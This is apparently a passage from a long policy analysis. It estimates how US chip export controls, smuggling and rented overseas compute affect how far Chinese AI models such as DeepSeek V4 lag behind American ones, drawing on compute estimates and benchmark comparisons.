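Faster progress in methods makes chips matter less and secrecy matter more. If methods improve 3x a year, a half-year delay in obtaining them adds about two and a half months to the lag, but at 20x a year it adds almost four months. Half a year is a plausible delay. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that knows the method on the first day has to do a training run, which may take three months.

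Anyone who uses one of the higher rates, such as 20x for methods, and then subtracts several months for distillation may also be double counting, because some of the measured progress in methods may come from distillation and other data made with stronger models.

It's hard to tell from a single model, such as DeepSeek's R1, whether a policy changed the lag. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. If methods improve 3x a year, the formula gives a lag of 10 months, but R1 came out just over four months after an American model with an equal score on one scale. Distillation worth a factor of about four would explain the difference, but so would much faster progress in methods or an error in the compute estimate, and we can't tell which from the release date.

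### Where the model fails

The formula wrongly treats compute and methods as separate. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with individual innovations removed to measure how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, together cutting the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use, saved more when the model used more compute. The team estimates that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. That estimate extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude from experiments that were tiny by commercial standards. If it is roughly right, a follower with fewer chips benefits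 less from the same published method, and the formula underestimates the follower's lag.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better methods stop helping once a developer lacks the training compute to use them. If both sides were at that limit, only compute would matter, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would be 12 months behind instead of 7. Some capabilities may also require a minimum scale. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, so a follower below the threshold could know the method in full and still gain nothing from it.

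Compute also helps developers find and test new methods. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, not final training runs. According to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer without the chips for large tests may have to wait to see what the leaders adopt, which lengthens d. Chip controls could therefore slow a follower's progress on methods as well as its training. But Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers into innovations that better-supplied American engineers did not make. Both effects are plausible, and the second would shorten the lag.

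One brilliant or disappointing model is very weak evidence about a policy, because developers and models vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, mostly among smaller models. Models from the same company also differed. After allowing for the developer and the release date, models near the top of the range got 41 times as much from their compute as models near the bottom. In the formula, a factor of 41 corresponds to 16 months. The spread should be smaller at the frontier, since leading companies presumably release their better efforts, and the study found that compute explained 80 to 90% of performance there. But the share was nearer three-quarters on a maths benchmark, and the data end in March 2025.

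The formula also needs a floor for distillation. Without one, it would put a follower with half the leader's compute and a threefold gain from distillation almost two months ahead of the leader, although a follower can't overtake a model merely by copying its answers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises a similar problem for methods. If leaders keep more of their discoveries to themselves, d could grow each year instead of staying constant, which would slow catch-up.

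Because of these flaws, the formula is best used to judge whether a claim is plausible. If someone says a rule that halved China's compute set the country back two years, they need to explain why the delay was so much longer than three months.

### What would count as evidence

A lasting change in the lag after a rule would be some evidence that the rule had an effect, especially if several benchmarks showed the change and no new kind of model had just appeared. But the expected change is small. If a rule cut the growth of Chinese compute from 5x to 3x a year, the measured lag would grow by about 2.3 months in the first year. Different tests of the same Chinese model can give lags that differ by twice that much. It would probably take two or three years of consistent data to see the effect, and the rules have seldom stayed the same for that long.

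One can also measure how a rule changed the follower's compute and calculate the lag from that. This avoids the noise in the benchmarks, but compute estimates are noisy too. For example, the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10 to 20% of China's computing performance. An estimate of R that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the calculated lag by three months, as much as a fairly severe policy would.

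Developers know more than outsiders about what held them up. Liang has repeatedly called access to chips his greatest challenge, and in 2026 Epoch AI quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.AI, as saying that the gap with the United States may be widening. Such statements deserve some weight, but a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a late model and a good argument for relaxing the rules. Developers rarely say how many months the shortage delayed their models. Some statements concern the use of AI rather than the timing of new models. In 2025 Wang Qi, a Tencent Cloud executive, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by limiting the capacity to run models. Spending figures, such as those that became available when MiniMax and Z.AI went public, are harder to slant than remarks in an interview.

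Comparing Chinese companies with one another would be more persuasive. Some were protected from a rule because they already had large stocks of chips or could rent them abroad, while others were exposed. Suppose the exposed companies' lag grew from six months to ten after the rule, while the protected companies' lag grew from six to seven. The protected companies' extra month would roughly measure everything else that changed, so the rule would account for three of the exposed companies' four extra months. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison. It works only if the two groups' lags would have grown equally without the rule, which is doubtful because the companies with the most chips tend to be richer and better staffed. Chinese developers publish their weights and methods, which lets exposed companies borrow from protected ones, so the comparison would understate the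 harm to China as a whole. There are also few companies to compare.

A missed release date is useful evidence because the developer's own plan provides an estimate of when the model would have come out without the rule. If a company had announced a model for March, lost a chip shipment to a new export rule in January and released the model in September, the rule would be a plausible cause of the delay. But software is often late for ordinary reasons, and companies can set optimistic dates. The case is strong only when internal plans from before the rule, purchase records and the length of the delay all point to the rule as the cause, and companies seldom publish this information.

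## Chip controls and the computing power Chinese developers have

At the end of 2025, the AI chips in China had roughly the computing power of one to two million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That was probably about a tenth of the world's total. The estimate of China's total is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers brought in, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chip controls can lengthen the lag only by making this supply smaller, worse or more expensive.

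### How US rules measure chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export rules, rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. According to National Law Review, TPP is twice the number of these steps a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800.

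BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips applies above 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. For Nvidia's newer chips, the threshold is about 334 B200s or 223 B300s. These are small numbers compared with what the leading American companies use. McGuire (2025) estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s.

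TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip reads its memory or exchanges data with other chips, though both speeds affect how useful the chip is for AI. Nvidia has twice designed a chip for China by reducing what the rules measured just enough to comply and keeping the rest of the chip's performance.

### What each rule let through

| In force from | What changed | What Chinese companies could still get |
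|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better | The H800; rented chips |
| November 2023 | Ban on the H800 and on sales to Chinese companies abroad | The H20; rented chips |
| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, reversed in July | Rented chips |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | The H200, if both governments agree; rented chips |
| November 2026 | Licences for large rentals outside the United States | Small or licensed rentals; chips in US data centres |

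BIS issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It covered only chips that combined high processing performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia's H800 had the same processing performance as the H100 but complied because its connections were slower. Slower connections hinder training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but good engineers can work around much of the problem.

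The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It stopped using connection speed as a test, which ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power but fast memory. Training depends mostly on processing power, while running a finished model depends more on memory speed, because the chip repeatedly rereads the weights as it generates text. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving customers. Nvidia sold hundreds of thousands of them in China and earned $12 billion to $15 billion from the chip in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

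Demand for the H20 rose further after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy the chip to run DeepSeek's models. In April the Commerce Department blocked sales of the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The department lifted the block in July, but the Chinese authorities kept the trade from resuming by telling companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. Brookings reports that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal and stopped making them.

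### Why nobody had bought the H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for export there. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies comfortably, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000 and does not qualify.

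The conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity they need. It may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen remote users, and the application must name any from China or seven other places. By default, BIS still refuses sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

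Even with the cap, the policy could greatly increase China's computing power. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wants to keep the controls, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. The three million figure was his assumption, not a forecast from Nvidia.

By mid-May 2026, US regulators had approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had not sold a single one to a Chinese company because the Chinese authorities would not let them buy. Brookings suggests several reasons. Beijing wants demand for domestic chips to stay high, even if Chinese models are somewhat worse for a few years. It also expects Washington to change the rules again once Chinese companies depend on the H200, as happened with the H20. And Chinese officials appear to care more about using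 AI throughout the economy than about having the best model.

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, offered two other explanations for Beijing's refusal. Some in Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, or Chinese companies may already have had better chips through smuggling, renting and purchases abroad. Both could be partly right. McGuire had called the earlier refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get a better chip. That became harder to believe after Beijing also turned down a chip with six times the processing power.

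In early 2026, the immediate obstacle to legal sales was the Chinese government. The American controls were partly responsible, because they gave Beijing a reason not to rely on American suppliers. But it is a mistake to count the missing H200s as chips that US rules kept out of China. Brookings' count stops in May, and later sales could change this assessment.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei, a telecommunications company, designs China's leading AI chips under the name Ascend. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the best American chips had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best. He projected from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that they would have 17 times as much in the second half of 2027. Under Huawei's plans, its new chips for 2026 have a lower total processing performance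 (TPP) than the 910C. Feith told the Senate in June that one of them, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged the H100.

Controls on chipmaking tools are the main reason. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep these machines out of China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is therefore stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. Feith complains that China still buys enormous volumes of less advanced tools from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers, so the controls are far from complete.

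Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 AI chips, according to the Commerce Department, to 400,000, according to people familiar with the company's plans. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, limited production. This memory is stacked and placed right beside the processor, and the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) in 2025, enough for 750,000 of its 910C chips, which contain two dies each. But it expected the memory shortage to limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 chips.

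It is also unclear how many of those dies came from China. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. He suspects that most or even all of Huawei's recent chips contain them. If so, Huawei's output in 2025 is weak evidence of what SMIC can make, and that output could fall when the Taiwanese stock runs out. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which set out further checks for chip factories and the companies that package their chips.

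The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that Feith cites, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million it expects from the United States. McGuire estimates Huawei's computing power at under 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1% in 2027. When he doubled his assumptions about Huawei's output, the share was only 5% in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

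These comparisons leave out other Chinese chipmakers, but including them would change little. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to the H20. 100,000 H20s have only about as much processing power as 15,000 H100s.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that controls push China to build its own chip industry, so any delay they cause is temporary. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* explains how this could happen. China had put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014 and aimed to supply 70% of its own chips by 2025, but it reached only about 30%, partly because Chinese customers preferred the better foreign products. The controls gave those customers a reason to switch, because a company that might soon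 lose its foreign supplier will accept a worse domestic chip and help its maker improve it.

Chinese companies' share of the chipmaking equipment sold in China rose from 10–15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The market research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

Market share is not very good evidence, however. A domestic supplier's share rises when foreign chips disappear, even if it makes no more chips than before. CSIS also notes that the gains in equipment probably come from tools for older kinds of chips. As for the AI chip market, Brookings puts the American share in China at zero, so the projection of 50% may already be out of date. (Brookings opposes further controls and has Google, which designs AI chips and rents out computing power, among its donors.)

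Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. He and McGuire also point to Nvidia's growing lead. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

Nvidia's growing lead over Chinese chipmakers is good evidence against the idea that China is about to become self-sufficient. It doesn't refute the critics' main claim, which is about what Chinese chipmakers would have achieved without the controls. Those chipmakers could be improving faster because of the controls and still be falling further behind Nvidia.

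The argument also applies much better to controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking tools. Huawei gains customers when Nvidia is kept out of China, but it has more trouble supplying them without EUV machines. The tool controls will probably matter more over the next two or three years, because a new chip industry takes longer than that to build. The 2030s are much harder to predict. Huawei says a new way of stacking chips will let it match TSMC's planned 1.4-nanometre generation by 2031, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an EUV machine with parts from older ASML models. Neither the stacking method nor the machine has yet produced AI chips in quantity.

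Relaxing the chip controls now might not slow the Chinese effort much either. Beijing is already keeping American chips out by itself.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers may have supplied more computing power than Huawei. An analysis that Feith cited estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of roughly 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power in China. Huawei's expected output for all of 2026 is between 210,000 and 550,000 H100-equivalents, counting a B300 as about 3.4 H100s based on total processing performance (TPP).

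The highest smuggling estimate is more than five times the lowest, as one would expect for a hidden trade. Court cases reveal only part of the smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, a large server maker. They allege a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia, which would be the largest export-control case in American history. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would have bought around 60,000 chips. That is about a tenth of the median estimate, so either most smuggling has not been prosecuted or the estimate is too high.

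*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Feith says Washington has done little in response to such reports, and that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

A national total of computing power doesn't show who has the chips. Reuters reported that Super Micro's buyers included two universities with close ties to the Chinese military. Chips scattered among universities and small resellers are of little use to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because a large training run needs thousands of them in one place. Smuggling could therefore account for a third of China's computing power but a much smaller share of what its leading AI developers use.

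### Rented chips

Chinese developers can use advanced chips remotely without smuggling, because the chips never enter China. After the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, with imports far out of proportion to their economies. According to National Law Review, the October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not expressly say whether that included chips whose computing power a Chinese company rented.

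For about a year, Chinese companies may also have been able to buy the chips outright for use abroad. The Biden administration had moved the ban on such sales into the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 worldwide licensing system that also covered model weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, which apparently left a gap in the controls. Feith says that Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS announced that such sales needed a licence. The number of chips Chinese companies bought in the meantime is unknown. As of December 2025, McGuire had found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China.

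Chinese companies may have rented a very large amount of computing power. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that they could use 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely, and calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing power by about 60%. (The 670,000 figure is close to the median smuggling estimate but counts different chips.) Brookings calls the scale of renting marginal but gives no figure, so the IAPS estimate is more useful, though it rests on press reports.

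The publicly known deals add up to much less than the reported total. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post from a company that installs data-centre equipment, lists 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Chinese company INF Tech rented in Indonesia, and $1.2 billion in contracts that gave Tencent access to 15,000 more through Datasection, a Japanese provider. If all of these are counted as B200s, they equal about 39,000 H100-equivalents, or 6% of the reported total. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly rent chips in South-East Asia too.

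### The November 2026 rule

On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule to address the renting of computing power, which took effect the same day. Its main provision requires suppliers of advanced AI chips or servers to get a licence if they know the hardware will go to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

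A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. The rule counts the combined computing power of linked data centres if they share work as one system. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. The duty continues after delivery, so an operator whose chips now serve European customers needs permission before it switches them to a large Chinese customer.

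Operators that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. Any effect on Chinese developers' computing power would therefore barely have begun by the end of 2026.

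The rule also now requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted, whatever the chips are for. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if their suppliers report each month what they shipped and to whom. That exemption does not cover the rule on renting, which also applies to American operators abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless everyone involved has prior approval.

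BIS reviews applications under both parts case by case. For the five countries, it considers American security interests, how well the country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates on enforcement. The rule could cut Chinese access sharply or hardly at all, depending on how many licences BIS grants. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions and further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

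The rule also tightens the supply of Chinese-designed chips. Chip factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers from China, the five added countries and some others.

Chinese companies can still use chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American data centres instead. They may also rent small amounts from many separate operators. That would be awkward for training a large model but practical for serving customers, because each request can go to a different site. Commercial recommendation systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees, are exempt too. The chips that run these systems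 can also train a language model, so BIS has to rely on suppliers to report honestly what their customers are doing.

The most disputed part of the rule is BIS's claim that much of this renting was already illegal, because the 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" in China covered chips that a Chinese company mainly used remotely. By BIS's reading, a licence was required whenever one such company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS also says that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

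Lawyers have good reason to doubt this. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the government had held this view of cloud computing for nearly twenty years. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services and would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

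The rule's authorship and wording are unusual too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. US documents now also use "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence", but the new term refers to the same chips and does not mean that they run superhuman systems.

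### China's share of the world's computing power

The two figures for China's total computing power at the start of this section come from estimates of smuggled and rented chips. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about a third of the total, the total is about two million. If renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would add 60% to the total, it is about 1.1 million. The smaller figure may exclude smuggled chips, since subtracting them from the larger figure leaves about 1.3 million.

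Few direct counts exist of China's share of the world's AI computing power. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in China in March 2025 and 75% in the United States, but it covers only a small part of what China has. Nvidia's output provides a rough check. The company expected to make about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, 80% of them Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as a B200, or 2.3 H100s, gives about nine million H100-equivalents. Its 2024 output, half as many chips and nearly all from older generations, adds about two million. China's one to two million H100-equivalents would be 10 to 18% of that total. The true share is lower, because Google, Amazon and AMD also make AI chips. A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025 is 10%, with a plausible range of 6 to 15%.

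The ratio between individual companies is often larger. Anthropic, for example, spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. China's technology giants are richer than these start-ups, but they also trail their American counterparts. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones in late 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

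McGuire blames the low Chinese spending mainly on the controls, since companies can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. The controls are partly responsible, but Beijing also turned away H20s and H200s that Chinese companies could have bought. Start-ups could rent Nvidia chips abroad throughout 2025, so those that still used a tenth as much computing power as Anthropic were probably limited more by a lack of money than by legal restrictions.

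A rough calculation can separate the effect of the controls from that of China's lower spending. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. If China had kept that share of the world's AI chips, everyone else would have three to four times as many as China. With China's share at a tenth, everyone else has nine times as many. The controls, together with Beijing's response to them, would then account for a factor of two to three, and China's lower spending for the remaining factor of three to four. If China's share is really 15%, the factor for the controls falls to between 1.4 and 1.9.

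The calculation probably overstates the effect of the controls. Nvidia's earlier revenue included a lot of gaming chips, and American spending on AI grew so quickly after ChatGPT that Chinese companies might not have kept up even with free access to chips. Investors' reluctance to fund developers who cannot get chips is a reason to think the effect is larger. Overall, the controls have probably cut the computing power inside China to about half of what it would otherwise have been, and renting computing power abroad has made up for a good part of that loss.

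## Whether less computing power slowed Chinese models

Chip controls have probably delayed the leading Chinese models by one to three months so far, and DeepSeek's by more. There is good evidence that Chinese developers run short of computing power, and DeepSeek's test results show fairly clearly how much a small training budget lowers performance. The evidence that the shortage delayed any particular model is much weaker. Most published estimates of the delay come from unnamed insiders or give no number.

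### What developers say

At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

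Lin's statement is the most useful of the public ones because it explains how a shortage of computing power could slow a developer. The developer has to serve its customers first, so its experiments wait. Lin also put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

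Other speakers put less weight on chips. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said that if computing power became the limit, the main bottlenecks would be chip production and software. But he thought China's shortage of people willing to take big risks on unproven ideas mattered more. When Tang Jie said at the same event that the gap with the United States may be widening, his reason was that most American models are closed, so successes among open models make China look closer than it is. His remark is therefore weaker evidence of a chip shortage than it looks. Feith, who wants stricter controls, told the Senate that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek describe chips as the major constraint on their ambitions, which fits Lin's remarks better than Yao's.

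Money is a constraint too. Liang Wenfeng's 2024 claim that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans and never money seems out of date. The Chinese news site 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), reported that by April 2026 DeepSeek was looking for outside investors, partly to pay for larger models. It also reported that DeepSeek had postponed training a model to generate images and other media because it lacked computing power and cash. Chan blames the shortage of computing power on both scarce capital and export controls. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

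Chinese developers are most specific about the trouble they have serving customers. In a footnote to its announcement of the V4 models, DeepSeek said that a lack of high-end computing power limited how many requests V4-Pro could handle. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot admitted in July 2025 that its new Kimi K2 was extremely slow, and concludes that the chip restrictions hurt most when companies run models for customers. It also suggests that the shortage explains why Chinese companies publish their weights, since a hosting company abroad can then run the model on chips that its developer cannot buy.

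A slow service doesn't make a model less capable, though it can delay a launch and take chips away from research. It also happens outside China. When DeepSeek's testers compared V4 with its rivals, they left some results blank because the services for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 were too busy to respond. They also gave up testing GPT-5.4 on very long texts because OpenAI's service failed to respond to many of their queries.

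Chinese developers can be short of usable chips even while the country has many unused ones. Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, cites media reports from 2025 suggesting that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in medium-sized data centres too unreliable to serve models at scale.

### Training on Huawei chips

The best-known case of a delayed Chinese model is DeepSeek V4, which came out in April 2026, 16 months after V3. Unnamed insiders told 36Kr that V4 was late because of internal disagreements and because DeepSeek was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. They also described a fairly serious training failure in mid-2025, when the company was adapting to the new chips.

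ChinaTalk infers that the move to domestic chips probably caused the failed run and delayed V4 by months. This is plausible, but the insiders did not say how many months of delay the failure caused. According to Mint, The Information had reported in mid-2025 that DeepSeek was holding back its latest model because it feared it could not serve the model quickly enough. That earlier explanation also involves a chip problem, but in serving customers rather than in training.

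Training runs also fail on Nvidia hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the finished models, describes serious instability during training and traces it to extreme values inside the network. The company's researchers fixed it by changing the training method.

DeepSeek apparently did most of the final training on Nvidia chips. Huawei said its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei's main achievement was running the finished models. The South China Morning Post reported that China's leading models still depended on American chips for training. This had not changed much by December 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that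 Chinese chipmakers still struggled to supply enough computing power for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

DeepSeek's history allows a rough comparison between companies exposed to the chip controls and companies protected from them. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily than DeepSeek on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, while DeepSeek took 16 months to replace V3. DeepSeek released improved models in between, including R1 and V3.2, but they were no larger than V3. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek lost its lead over its Chinese competitors during those 16 months.

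The comparison is suggestive, but the two companies also differed in other ways. DeepSeek lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, and it did little to make money from its sudden fame. It also faced more pressure than other laboratories to show that Chinese chips were good enough. US rules were one reason for that pressure, since showing this would have been less urgent if Nvidia's chips had been freely available. But Moonshot was under the same rules and rented Nvidia chips instead. The delay therefore seems to have resulted partly from the controls and partly from how DeepSeek and Beijing responded to them.

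### What a larger training budget buys

DeepSeek publishes enough about its models for outsiders to estimate how much compute it used to pretrain them. For each token (a word or piece of a word), pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per weight the model uses. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, which uses 37 billion weights on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

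The leading American companies don't publish these figures for their newest models, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, using all 405 billion weights for each one, which took about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations. V4-Pro came out 21 months later, and its training took about a quarter as many operations. This comparison leaves out post-training, and it somewhat exaggerates DeepSeek's disadvantage because models that use only some of their weights for each token get more out of the same compute.

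DeepSeek's pretraining compute tripled between V3 and V4-Pro. Over the same period, the compute used for leading models would have grown about 8.5-fold at the long-run trend of 5x a year. By the formula given earlier, falling behind that trend should have lengthened DeepSeek's lag by almost five months. Benchmark estimates of V4-Pro's lag range from two to eight months, which is too wide to confirm this.

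The national chip shortage doesn't directly explain why V4-Pro was this small. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At the same efficiency, V4-Pro would have taken about 8.3 million, or five weeks on 10,000 chips. Those chips are at most about 1% of the AI chips in China, and a determined government or a rich company could have found them. Unless DeepSeek could not afford a larger run, the shortage must matter more at other stages, such as running the many experiments before a final run, trying again after a failure and serving customers.

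*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (arithmetic operations). DeepSeek planned to fix this by scaling up pretraining, which it did in V4, so its explanation can be checked.

On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual knowledge, the V3.2 base model scored 28.3 and the V4-Pro base model scored 55.2. V4-Pro also had newer data and methods, but V4-Flash had them too and scored just 30.1 with only about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. Most of the improvement must have come from V4-Pro's greater size and additional compute. This is the clearest evidence that limited training compute makes a Chinese model worse at something.

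The budget matters much less for some other abilities. The table gives DeepSeek's own results for the finished models at their highest reasoning settings. The last column has the best score among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Best American |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition maths) | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.7 |
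| Apex (harder maths) | 33.0 | 38.3 | 60.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (multi-step computer tasks) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 75.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual knowledge) | 34.1 | 57.9 | 75.6 |

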